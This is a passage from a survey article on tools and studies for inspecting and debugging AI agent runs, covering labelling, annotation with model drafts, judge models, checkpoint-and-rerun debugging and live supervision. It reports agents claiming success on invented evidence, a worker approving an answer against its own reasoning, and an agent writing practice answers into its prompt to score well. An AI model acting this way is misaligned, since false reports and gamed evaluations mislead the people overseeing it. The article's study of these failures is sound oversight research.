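An ignored result is harder to show, because it appears as a missing arrow. If nothing leads from the test at step 6 to the edit at step 31, the agent may have forgotten the test result, or it may have acted on it without repeating any name or value from it. Wu and colleagues marked 234 true links in ten runs by hand to check how well the program finds them. They describe the first results as promising but give no accuracy figure, and they have not tested the tool with users. Their examples come from scientific tasks, so the tool's value for coding runs is also unproven.

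### When a label is wrong

A wrong label can mislead more than a raw log, because the reader sees the colour or arrow before the text. When a relation is rare, most of the labels marking it can be wrong, even if the annotators are careful. If 1 action in 100 contradicts its thought and an annotator also wrongly marks 2% of the other 99, the graph will show about three misalignments per 100 steps, two of them false. Bouzenia and Pradel discussed unclear cases together, but acknowledge that their labels may be subjective.

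Rules make different mistakes. Graphectory's published rules treat `sed` as an editing command, and once a patch has occurred they count any `python` command as validation. But `sed` can also just print part of a file. Consider this invented run, with the phases that a literal reading of the rules would give:

```
ls django/db                  L
sed -n '1,50p' client.py      P   (only prints 50 lines)
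python reproduce_bug.py       V   (tests the unchanged program)
submit
```

The run is labelled LPV, the ideal sequence, even though the agent changed nothing. The correct label would be LLL. Someone who opens the second node will notice the error, but it is invisible in a Sankey diagram of thousands of runs. Liu and colleagues do not report how often their phase labels are wrong.

A graph can mislead even when its labels are correct. If an agent sensibly reruns the same test after every edit, the graph merges the test runs into one node and draws loops, which make the agent look stuck. Liu and colleagues manually checked a sample of the graphs that simple rules had flagged as inefficient, and found that none of the flagged patterns in the validation phase was a real inefficiency.

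Labelling errors matter more when software acts on the labels. Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that follows the phases during a run. For example, if SWE-agent skips validation, the monitor cancels the step and sends the agent a warning. On 86 tasks with persistent problems, the share of solved tasks rose by 6.9 to 23.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The baseline, without the monitor, counted a task as solved only if every retained run had solved it. In the mislabelled run above, such a monitor would let the agent submit an unchanged program. It would also block a good patch if the agent had tested it with a command that the rules did not recognise.

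## Labelling steps with a model's help: Annotrace and two studies of 2026

Labelling 120 coding runs by hand took months, and Graphectory's fixed rules can label a command as an edit when it only prints a file. A language model can instead draft the labels for people to correct. This saves time, but people who start from a draft may overlook its errors.

Huang and colleagues at University College London built Annotrace around this division of work and presented it in October 2026. Three of its six adapters read the formats of monitoring systems (OpenTelemetry, LangSmith and Langfuse). The others read plain chat messages, a public set of failed runs called Who&When, and the logs of a question-answering system in which a coordinator directs several workers. Each adapter looks for a marker that no other format contains, so users don't need to know which format their file is in.

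The result is an ordered list of steps, each with an actor, a kind (such as "tool call") and a nesting depth. Because steps are nested, an error could be counted twice. If a worker makes four searches and returns one reply, a mistake in the third search could count against both the search and the reply. Annotrace therefore leaves a step unselected when it contains finer steps. Some logs store those finer steps in a single text field, with tags separating the worker's thoughts, searches, results and answers. The adapter splits this text into cycles of thought, action and response.

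### A codebook made of questions

Annotrace has no fixed list of errors. Users write their own codebook as a set of questions, each with its own labels. They can restrict a question to certain kinds of step, or make it depend on an earlier answer. An invented codebook might look like this:

```
Q1  Was this step correct?      Yes / No / Irrelevant
    applies to: every step
Q2  What went wrong?            Wasted search / False statement /
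                                Contradicts own reasoning
    ask only if Q1 = No
```

Users who don't know where to begin can ask a model to suggest questions and labels. They describe their goal in one line, and the model reads ten randomly chosen runs and proposes up to three questions with up to four labels each, along with rules for applying the labels. Users can edit or reject the proposal. When the goal was to find the step that caused a wrong answer, a model proposed Q1 above and a rule that annotators should choose "No" only for a clear mistake.

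The model then labels a run before the person does, answering the same questions in the same words. Annotrace stores whether each answer came from the model or a person. A suggestion never overwrites a human decision, and a suggestion that the annotator edits becomes the annotator's answer. The model's answer can still influence someone who has yet to decide, and the annotator may have checked an unchanged suggestion carefully or never read it.

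### A correct answer after eight wasted searches

Huang and colleagues illustrate the tool with a run on HotpotQA, in which the coordinator sends parts of a question to workers. The last column answers "Was this step correct?":

| Step | Actor | What happened | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Asks for notable American character actors | No |
| 2 | Worker e2 | Answers "Charlie Chaplin" after four search cycles | No |
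| 3 | Coordinator | Asks the same question again | No |
| 4 | Worker e2 | Answers "Marlon Brando" after four more cycles | No |
| 5 | Coordinator | Asks who owns KWPW | Yes |
| 6 | Worker e1 | Answers "Bill McCutcheon" after two cycles | Yes |
| 7 | Coordinator | Asks whether he is an actor | Yes |
| 8 | Worker, third cycle | Reasons that he is a software engineer, but answers "yes" | No |
| 9 | Final answer | Bill McCutcheon | Yes |

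Outcome feedback on this run would be positive, yet five of the nine rows contain a fault. Steps 1 to 4 wasted eight search cycles but did no other harm. Step 8 is more worrying, because the coordinator had asked for a check and the worker approved the answer against its own reasoning. The same behaviour could let a wrong answer through in another run.

A reader would miss the contradiction in step 8 in a viewer that showed only the workers' replies, since the reply was a plain "yes". It is visible only because the adapter split the worker's text into cycles. The Yes/No label does not distinguish between faults such as a repeated question and a failed check, but a follow-up question like Q2 would.

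### How much 22 answers can show

Huang and colleagues tested the splitting on 40 runs of this system that an earlier project had divided by hand into 235 units. The adapter produced the same 235 units, so researchers could carry the old labels over. This is good evidence that one of the six adapters works on the format it was built for, but it doesn't test the labels.

Two models annotated the same six runs and agreed on 20 of 22 answers (91%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.73. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of agreement would be about 71% to 99%. Answers from the same run are probably not independent, so the true interval is probably wider.

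More data of this kind would still provide little evidence about human labels. Two models may make the same mistake, for example if both read only the "yes" in step 8 and miss the reasoning before it. Huang and colleagues report no comparison with human annotators and no user study. A model labels a run in three to five seconds, but it is unknown how long a person needs to check the labels properly.

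### How command-line agents fail

In a much larger study, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026), people also corrected a model's draft. The study examined coding agents that work through a command line. It combined three scaffolds with seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that tests the final state of the agent's computing environment. This produced 1,794 complete runs with more than 63,000 steps. The agents failed in 1,184 of the runs.

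Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. Two annotators from a team of four then reviewed each failed run in full, checked the evidence and decided on the final labels. Their kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

The annotators marked up to three points in every failed run. In one example, an agent tried to enter a code repository, but the command failed without an error message. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong folder:

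| Point | Meaning | Median step, all failed runs | Step in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that led to the failure | 7 | 2 (the command fails silently) |
| Lock-in | After this, the agent never recovers | about 12 | 6 (it starts work in the wrong folder) |
| First visible sign | The trajectory first shows that something is wrong | about 16 | 23 (Git reports that there is no repository) |

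A typical failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error usually came in the first quarter. A developer who starts with the error message at step 23 has to go back 21 steps to find the cause.

The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, although the medians in the table are about five steps apart. In 39% of the failed runs the agent had no time to recover, while in 239 runs it had more than ten steps to do so. Lock-in is also judged in hindsight. Zhao and colleagues observed that the agents did not recover, and acknowledge that this doesn't prove they could not have.

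In 57.9% of the failed runs, the decisive error was that the agent ignored, forgot or misread information it needed and already had. Another 32.8% of these errors came from a lack of knowledge or skill, and most of the rest came from obstacles in the environment. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was an unchecked assumption. For example, one agent received the message "sudo: not found", which means a program for running commands with administrator rights isn't installed. The agent assumed it lacked permission to create a folder where the user wanted it and eventually created one elsewhere.

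This is encouraging for people who read trajectories, because a trajectory often contains the evidence against a mistake. The agent's closing statements are less useful, because in 26% of the failed runs the agent claimed success based on invented evidence, usually at or after lock-in. Only 18% of the agents stopped soon after lock-in. Another 24% spent most of their remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, which accounted for 39% of all wasted steps.

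An error label alone does not predict failure, since 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error that the agent later fixed. Whether the agent responded to signs of an error was a better predictor. It responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before lock-in.

### Two annotators, one draft

Both annotators worked from the same draft by Claude, so some of their agreement may be agreement with Claude. The kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 may therefore support these findings less strongly than they appear to. Zhao and colleagues call the annotators independent, presumably because neither saw the other's labels, but both could still have inherited the same error from the draft.

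Suppose a draft gives the wrong label for 20% of runs. Two annotators check it, and each of them either corrects a wrong label or overlooks the error. They never change a correct one. The table compares attentive annotators, who each catch half of the errors, with hurried ones, who each catch a tenth:

| Share of all runs | Attentive | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Draft correct, both keep it | 80% | 80% |
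| Draft wrong, both correct it | 5% | 0.2% |
| Draft wrong, only one corrects it | 10% | 3.6% |
| Draft wrong, both keep it | 5% | 16.2% |
| **Agreement between annotators** | **90%** | **96.4%** |

The hurried pair agree more often but leave over three times as many errors in the final labels. Discussion can't correct these errors because annotators discuss only the runs they disagree on.

The workload gave annotators a reason to hurry. Another project reported that labelling a long coding run took 40 minutes. At that rate, reading 1,184 failed runs twice would take almost 1,600 hours, or about ten full working weeks for each member of a team of four. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the annotators changed the draft. That figure would be very useful, because two annotators who often reject a draft and still agree with each other are probably not just following it.

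Psychologists call this pull towards a first suggestion anchoring. Researchers have studied it in other kinds of annotation, though apparently not yet for agents' trajectories. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts assigned topics to documents with or without a model's suggestions. Their agreement with the model, measured by average kappa, was 0.439 when they worked alone and 0.715 when they saw its suggestions. The quality of the suggestions doesn't explain this gap, because good suggestions would also have matched more of the labels that experts chose on their own.

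Annotators can also agree more while producing worse labels. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) cites an older finding that annotators agreed more when they edited a program's grammatical labels than when they started from scratch. In the paper's own experiment, labels based on a program's draft were worse than labels that people made from scratch and then reviewed.

Other results are more reassuring. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that an expert with suggestions and an expert without them agreed about as well as two experts without them. Some bias towards the model remained, and in one of the two subject areas it persisted after the suggestions stopped. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of the suggestions.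 *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) did find anchoring among crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, but leaves open whether specialists would resist it better.

Anchoring is therefore possible but not certain. The risk is probably higher with trajectories, because rejecting a label can mean searching dozens of steps for a better one. But the evidence Claude cited gave the annotators something concrete to check.

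One remedy is to show annotators the model's answer only after they have given their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying what texts reveal about their speakers, did this. The model could still help by pointing out cases that annotators had missed, which in that project was often about half of the examples of a label when they worked through large batches. Annotrace shows the model's answer first.

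Labelling everything from scratch may be too much work for a study the size of Zhao and colleagues'. People who have not seen the draft could instead label a random sample of, say, 100 runs. If their labels matched the published ones about as well as the original annotators' labels matched each other, the draft probably did little harm.

### People judging a model's criticism

In *Counsel*, published in June 2026, Pisupati and colleagues asked people to grade the flags that judge models had raised. The dataset covers 225 trajectories from customer service and data science and contains 1,131 human verdicts.

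The judges saw only the steps up to the one in question, as they would if they were monitoring a live run. The annotators saw the complete trajectory. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, ran twice, with high and low reasoning effort:

| Judge | Flags | Right step, sound reasoning | Right step, poor reasoning | Wrong flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
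| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

In the paper's abstract, the strongest judge has about 88% agreement on location and 65% on reasoning. The counts in the results section give slightly lower figures, with 84% and 58% for GPT-OSS-120B with high effort and 87% and 60% for Qwen3.

Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort to high cut its wrong flags from 187 to 68. At that setting it found 362 truly faulty steps, while Qwen3 found only 216, though Qwen3's flags were slightly more reliable. A developer who wants few false alarms might prefer Qwen3, and one who worries about missed errors would choose GPT-OSS-120B.

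In about a quarter of all flags, the judge picked the right step but gave a poor reason. These flags are a problem as drafts, because an annotator who sees that something is wrong with the step may accept the explanation too. Some of the disagreement may also come from the judges' instructions, which were to flag unnecessary or inefficient actions as errors.

Pisupati and colleagues also tested whether the human verdicts could improve an agent. They put 20 example criticisms into the instructions of either a customer service agent or a judge that could ask the agent to retry a step. They compared three selections of examples (only good, only bad, and mixed) with a baseline without examples. Of the six combinations, only giving the judge only good examples led to a statistically significant improvement. The effects were small, and there is a fair chance that one of six comparisons will look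 significant by luck. The result justifies another attempt, as Pisupati and colleagues suggest, but does not yet justify collecting such verdicts for this purpose.

### How well models find errors alone

Measuring how many errors a judge misses, which *Counsel* cannot do, requires trajectories in which people have looked for the errors themselves. Three sets from 2025 serve as common references:

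- MAST, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, is a list of 14 ways in which systems of several agents fail, such as "incorrect verification". It comes with human labels for whole runs.
- Who&When, by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, contains 184 failed runs of such systems. For each one, a person named the agent responsible and the decisive step.
- TRAIL covers all the errors in a run, including the minor ones. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, collected 148 runs with 1,987 spans, in which four annotators found 841 errors.

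TRAIL's annotators went through every model call and tool call in order. For each error, they recorded the span, category, evidence, description and impact. TRAIL also tests models as judges, and their prompt adds a rule for repeated errors. They must mark the last instance if an agent called a tool too often, and the first instance of any other error.

*Counsel*'s figure of two hours of human annotation per SWE-bench trajectory also comes from TRAIL. Labelling took 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking took 20 minutes each. Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement because reviewers changed only 5 to 6% of the spans. But the reviewers were checking existing labels, so anchoring may have inflated agreement here too.

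The models of early 2025 did badly on TRAIL. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified both the location and the category of an error with 18% accuracy on the question-answering runs and 5% on the coding runs. The coding runs were too long for three of the eight models to process. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports an audit in which GPT-4o, an even older model, had to name a single faulty step in each run. It never picked the right step, whereas always choosing the middle step would have been correct in 10% of the question-answering runs.

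Newer systems do better, but their scores are hard to compare because papers define location accuracy on TRAIL differently. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the share of a judge's flags that hit a labelled span. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of labelled spans that the judge finds. If a run has six labelled spans and the judge flags only one of them and nothing else, it scores 100% by the first definition and 17% by the second.

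In Sanayei and colleagues' own system, Sauron, one model searches the trajectory and makes claims about it, such as that a lookup returned a certain amount. A separate model checks each claim against the part of the trajectory it cites, and only confirmed claims can support a verdict. Sauron beat TRAIL's own judge on all three of the benchmark's measures.

Sauron did especially well on narrower questions. It judged 2,586 criteria that people had also judged, such as whether an agent consulted a certain account before reporting a total. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it found 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of the criteria it reported as unmet were in fact unmet. This suggests that a specific codebook helps a model at least as much as it helps a person. Checking whether a known requirement was met is easier than searching a long run for anything that might be wrong.

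A model can also disagree with a human label without being wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude find the origin of the failure in 88 runs from Who&When. Claude chose the same step as the human annotators in 40 runs and an earlier step in 37. Part of the gap arises because Claude looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, such as a false assumption in the plan, whereas the human annotators looked for the step whose correction would have prevented it. The researchers checked by hand the 11 runs in which Claude chose a later step, but they report no wider human check of its labels.

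Wang and colleagues also found a problem with the human labels. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of Who&When, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and stopped the run. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had given. In 21 of those 25, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator. These agents may have made real mistakes earlier, but a developer who relied on the labels would not learn about the crash.

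*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested human judgement more directly. A person and several recent models looked for the mistake in 30 failed runs. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answer as the person in 15 runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in six and GPT-6 Astra in five. The paper also estimates how the agent's chance of success changed during a run, which gives a standard independent of anyone's opinion. The person named a step in 23 runs, but only two of these steps fell in the stretch where the run was decided, and ten came after the agent could no longer recover.

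## Editing a message and rerunning the agents: AGDebugger and AgentGUI

Blaming a step for a failure means predicting that the run would have gone better with a different step. A developer can test this prediction by rerunning the agents, but not by reading the run. AGDebugger, a tool from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, lets a developer go back to an earlier message, change it and have the agents carry on from there. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues released the code and presented the tool at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025).

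Before building AGDebugger, the researchers interviewed five developers at Microsoft who had used AutoGen, a framework in which agents work together by sending each other messages. The developers read each run as a single text file of 50 to more than 100 wordy messages. Their agents often made a sensible plan, carried out the first few steps and then got stuck. The developers had no way to return to the last good point and try something else. Four complained that they had to restart the whole task to test any change to an agent. The original error might not come back in the new run.

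### The queue, the checkpoint and the fork

In AutoGen, every message passes through a central queue. AGDebugger lets the user run or pause this queue, release one message at a time, and add a message for one agent or for all of them.

Going back works like this:

1. Before an agent processes a message, AGDebugger saves a checkpoint of every agent. Each agent's code must include two functions for this, `save_state` and `load_state`.
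2. The user picks an earlier message and edits it, or leaves it as it is to try the same thing again.
3. AGDebugger loads the checkpoint for that message and forks the run into a new session. The old session remains available.
4. When the user resumes, the message goes back into the queue and the agents continue.

An overview shows each session as a column of small rectangles, one per message. A dash marks the fork, and the messages that a session shares with the one before it are paler. With invented message numbers, a run with two edits would look like this:

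```
message    session 1    session 2    session 3
1–20       original     shared       shared
21         original     shared       EDITED
22–40      original     shared       new
41         original     EDITED       new
42–70      original     new          new
answer     wrong        wrong        right
```

The user can colour the rectangles by sender, recipient or message type, which makes it easy to see whether an edit brought in a different agent. Clicking a rectangle opens the message.

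### Why cutting the text is not enough

A user can rewind an ordinary chat with a language model by deleting everything after a certain message. This may not be enough with an agent, because the agent may also have changed something outside the chat. *Revisable by Design* (2026) therefore separates an agent's context, which software can always cut, from the state of the world, which software can restore only in part.

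If a developer deletes step 3 of the bridge run from the context, the wrong date stays in notes.txt but the agent has no record of writing it, a combination that never occurred in the original run. If the agent opens the file, it may treat the date as a fact that somebody else checked. The developer would then be watching how the agent responds to this mismatch rather than to the correction.

AGDebugger avoids some of these mismatches by saving each agent's state. For the Web Surfer, an agent that operates a browser, the checkpoint includes the current page's address and scroll position, but not the state of the scripts running on the page or anything stored on the website's server. Epperson and colleagues call this "good enough" because a complete copy would be cumbersome and probably impossible, and because the agents look at their surroundings again before they continue.

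That is usually reasonable, but a missing detail can matter. Suppose the Web Surfer has sorted a table by clicking a column heading, and the user goes back to the message just after the click. The browser reloads the page, which undoes the sort. If the user's edit tells the agent to read the first row, the agent will report the wrong row, and the user may conclude that the edit was a bad idea.

Runs restarted from the same saved state can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each of them five times, and let a fixed program without a language model continue from there. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the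 24 states at a 5% failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The saved state did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls would fail. Once they saved this position too, all 24 states matched the original run.

The program received the same final grade in every case, so comparing only the outcomes would have hidden the problem. Developers can check their own tools by restoring a state, changing nothing, and comparing what follows with the original run. If the run involves a language model, they can't expect an exact match, so they have to compare how often each result occurs.

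### One edit to the baseball question

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. One was how many at bats (turns at batting) the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The correct answer is 519. They gave the question to Magentic-One, a team of five agents, including an Orchestrator and a Web Surfer. The team returned a wrong answer after 71 messages.

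People who read this run found several errors. The Web Surfer misread the table of statistics, the Orchestrator's requests were too general, and the agents tended to fall back on a famous player from that team. One participant made this edit, paraphrased here:

| | The Orchestrator's request to the Web Surfer |
|---|---|
| Original | Find the player with the most walks in the team's 1977 statistics and give his at bats. |
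| Edited | Sort the batting table by walks, highest first, and give the at bats from the first row. |

The new request replaces a question about baseball with two actions on a web page. What the user can learn from it depends on the agent's response:

- If the agent sorts the table and returns 519, the original request was probably too vague.
- If it sorts the table but returns a different number, it probably has trouble reading the table.
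- If it doesn't sort the table, the user has learned little about either explanation.

Even in the first case, the edit fixes only this one message. The user knew that sorting would help, but the Orchestrator may write an equally vague request for the next question. The developer still has to improve the Orchestrator's instructions and test them on other tasks.

### What fourteen people did with it

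In the first study, six people looked for errors in two failed runs, using the full tool for one and a version without resets or the overview for the other. They had 15 minutes per run and read for about 10 minutes before making any edit. They described the errors equally well with both versions, but five of the six preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit messages.

This suggests that most of the work is finding a suspicious message, which AGDebugger leaves to the user. Users could start from messages flagged by a judge model, although such models still miss many errors. The reduced version also displayed the messages in a readable form, so the study does not show whether AGDebugger is better than a raw log.

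In the second study, eight other people each had 30 minutes to steer one failed run to the right answer. They received a list of the errors that the first group had found. They made 24 edits:

| Kind of edit | Number | Example from the baseball task |
|---|---|---|
| Add more specific instructions | 14 | Sort the table before reading it |
| Simplify the instructions | 5 | Ask only who the player is |
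| Change the plan | 5 | Look for a Python library with baseball statistics |

Participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, and the overview and the option to send new messages 4.1 each. But only two of the eight reached the right answer. One changed the plan so the agents used code instead of searching the web, and the other had them sort a table first. Epperson and colleagues count the second edit as a simplification, but their example of adding instructions is a very similar request, so the numbers in the table are approximate.

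Both successful participants had edited early messages. When an edit comes late, the long context before it still repeats the old plan, and the model may follow that instead. One frustrated participant added an instruction in capital letters telling the agent what not to do. Two successes are too few to establish that early edits work better, but the repeated plan is a plausible reason why they might.

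Participants also needed to know how the agents worked. For example, the Web Surfer can handle only one task per instruction, but some participants asked it to visit three websites before replying. AGDebugger also lets users change an agent's general instructions or its model, but no participants did, and their comments suggested they were afraid of breaking something.

Neither study shows that rerunning a conversation leads to a better diagnosis. The best evidence for interactive debugging comes from coding agents. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger with breakpoints, which stop the agent at chosen points so that the developer can inspect and edit its prompts or tool calls. In a study of twelve people, those who used it found bugs in the agents' scaffolds 60% of the time, compared with 17% for those who had only raw logs. Scores on questions about a trajectory were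 nearly equal, at 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with raw logs. AgentStepper also summarises each event in a sentence and shows how the code changed, so breakpoints and editing may not explain all of the difference in bug finding.

### One changed result may be luck

A single successful rerun is weak evidence that an edit helped, since the model's randomness may explain the new result. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that the outputs of models running on a provider's servers vary even at the setting meant to remove this randomness.

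Epperson and colleagues recommend running the same edit several times. AGDebugger can also provide the unedited reruns for comparison, because users can reset to a message without changing it. Consider three invented edits, each with ten reruns per version:

| | Edited message | Unedited message | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 8 of 10 succeed | 1 of 10 succeeds | The edit helps |
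| Edit B | 8 of 10 succeed | 7 of 10 succeed | The original failure was bad luck |
| Edit C | 3 of 10 succeed | 3 of 10 succeed | The edit does little or nothing |

A developer who reran each edit once could see all three succeed. Repeatedly rerunning only the edited versions would expose edit C, but A and B would still look equally good.

The more edits someone tries, the more likely it is that at least one rerun succeeds by chance. If the unedited agents succeed 30% of the time, five edits that don't help, with one rerun each, have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. Epperson and colleagues chose tasks on which their team failed consistently, so its success rate without edits was probably much lower. But even at 5%, 24 such edits would produce two or more right answers about a third of the time, so the two successes in their study could be due to chance.

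Detecting a small difference requires many reruns. If an edit made no difference, a gap at least as large as 7 successes in 10 edited runs versus 3 in 10 unedited runs would still occur about 18% of the time. With 14 of 20 versus 6 of 20, that probability drops to about 3%.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why it matters to rerun the unedited version too. It adapts AGDebugger so that a model finds the suspected error and writes the edit. The software then reruns the edited version three times and counts the diagnosis as validated if at least two reruns succeed. On three sets of questions, 15%, 16% and 35% of the diagnoses passed. The rule ignores how often the unedited version would have succeeded. If that happened 30% of the time, about 22% of useless edits would pass, compared with about 3% if it happened 10% of the time. In one of the sets, giving the agents feedback on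 their final answer and letting them run for another round rescued none of the 26 failed runs. This suggests that runs in that set rarely succeeded by luck, but those agents continued from the end of the run and not from the step that the edit changed.

Another 29% to 67% of DoVer's diagnoses were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the edit. In one case, the Web Surfer was told to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved how the agent read PDF files, DoVer solved three of the inconclusive cases. So an edit can fail because the agent lacks a tool, even if the developer was right about where the run went wrong.

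Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do compare edited and unedited reruns. In their simulated back office of an online shop, small models failed 62 tasks. Thirteen stronger models then each chose one step per failed run and replaced the action there. The original model continued five times from the new action and five times from its own old one. Three edits to a single 44-step run show how much the comparison matters:

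| Edit | Edited version | Unedited version, same step |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 succeed | 0 of 5 succeed |
| Refund 12.26 instead of 2.66 euros at step 42 | 0 of 5 succeed | 3 of 5 succeed |
| Rewrite the email to the customer at step 43 | 5 of 5 succeed | 1 of 5 succeeds |

The unedited version's success rate depends on the step where the rerun starts, so both versions have to start at the same step. The new refund apparently did harm, although five reruns per version are too few to be sure. Across all 62 failures, restarting at a random step without any change succeeded 27.7% of the time, so a developer who ignored this would wrongly credit many edits for successes.

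An early edit is especially hard to judge because the model makes every later decision again, so the rerun may succeed because of a lucky choice 30 messages later. Shah's method repeats each step of the run without an edit and looks for the last point where this still changes the outcome. He tested it only on small artificial examples where he knew the cause in advance.

### Actions that cannot be undone

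Going back to an earlier checkpoint does not recall an email that an agent has already sent, and the rerun may send a second one. Epperson and colleagues acknowledge that AGDebugger can reset only the agents' internal state and those actions that the software can undo.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes three cases. An agent can fully reverse some actions, such as writing in an unsent draft. It can compensate for others, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken notification, although the recipient may already have acted on the first message. It can't take back a completed payment or restore a permanently deleted archive. The paper recommends that an interface list the effects that will remain after a rollback, so that users don't assume the rollback undid everything.

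Whether an action can be undone can depend on what has happened since, as well as on the tool. Overwriting notes.txt is easy to undo if the scaffold kept a copy, but if a colleague has since added a line to the file, restoring the copy deletes that line. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested recovery with files, databases and web browsers and found that it depended on what the software had saved and what had changed since. They also sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility, with rules that account for a tool call's arguments. These ratings are still drafts. A reviewer with an AI's help approved ratings for 148 tools, and only 75 of those ratings matched the originals.

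Few systems offer rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found it in 27 of 435 works, and undoing effects outside the system was rarer still. Developers who want to rerun agents freely can give them mock tools, as Shah does in his demonstrations. When an agent is doing real work, someone has to step in before it takes a harmful action.

Intervening at the right moment may require a different skill from explaining a failure afterwards. Canale and Soulis also showed models the same failed runs step by step, without revealing how they ended. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the model could let the action proceed or replace it, but it could intervene only once per run. Of four models that did both tasks, three did about equally well at each. The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, raised the success rate by 45 points when it diagnosed finished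 runs but by only 31 points when it watched them step by step. It often used its one intervention early to tell the agent to read something, and the agent could still make its mistake afterwards. Canale and Soulis did not test people.

### AgentGUI: redirecting an agent during the run

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues at ETH Zürich, 2026) describes a tool for researchers and developers to supervise several agents running at once, sometimes for hours or days. The tool runs on the user's own computer and shows each agent at a desk in a pixel-art office.

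Opening a desk gives the user several views of the run:

- a feed that separates the agent's reasoning from its tool calls and their results
- a timeline that shows how long each activity took
- a console with the commands and code that the agent ran
- a log of every model call and the amount of text it used
- previews of the files that the agent has created

AgentGUI mainly supports Hermes, an open-source scaffold. It also has experimental support for the Claude Agent SDK, which contains the agent loop behind Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Both kinds of agent appear in the same interface. If a Hermes agent delegates work, its sub-agents appear next to its desk, each with its own trajectory.

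A user can redirect an agent in three ways. They can send a message, which interrupts the agent and gives it a new instruction. They can edit the task description, which the agent rereads only after finishing its current turn. They can also switch models in the middle of the task, for example when a small one has got stuck. Microsoft's Magentic-UI also lets people intervene and helps them plan the task with the agent.

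If a user saw the bridge agent write "Moss 1937" to notes.txt in AgentGUI, they could send the message "1937 is when work began. Correct the file." The agent would fix the date before giving its answer, without anyone restoring an earlier state, but both the mistake and the correction would remain in its context. In AGDebugger, the user could go back to a point before the mistake and continue without it, provided that the checkpoint included the file. They could also compare the two sessions. A live correction produces only one continuation, so the user can't tell whether the agent would have noticed the mistake itself.

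Live supervision depends on people understanding a run quickly, and the ETH researchers tested this with eight participants. Each read one finished run in AgentGUI and another in the standard Hermes dashboard, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each:

| | AgentGUI | Hermes dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 90 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Correct answers | 93% | 80% |

The difference in time was statistically significant, and participants found AgentGUI less demanding. The difference in accuracy is less certain, because one score of 50% lowered the dashboard's average.

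The quiz also told participants where to look for the relevant information, so it measured how quickly they could find facts, not whether they would notice a problem unprompted. In one run, for example, the agent had to improve a prompt for answering medical questions, but it broke the rules by writing the practice answers into the prompt. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the test. A supervisor would want to stop this as it happened. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether any participant noticed it, and they leave live steering by people to future work. The runs lasted 19 to 40 minutes, whereas AgentGUI is intended for runs that take hours or days.

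They did test automated steering. AgentGUI includes a manager, a language model that breaks a task into criteria, checks them against the trajectory and files, and tells the agent what is missing. In the experiment, small models had to extract information from 98 files in an invented patient's record and produce 15 documents. If any were missing, a larger model acted as manager and sent the agent back to work. Each agent model attempted the task 50 times:

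| Size of the agent's model (parameters) | Complete before the audit | Complete after one audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained the most. It had tried to save some documents where the sandbox didn't allow it to write. The manager noticed they were missing, and the agent saved them again. But the scoring program checked only whether the documents existed, not whether their contents were correct.

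Only incomplete runs got a second attempt, so the completion rate could not fall. The agents might have finished some of these runs if given another turn without the manager's comments, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

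## Whether users find an agent's errors by reading its steps: studies with a computer-use agent

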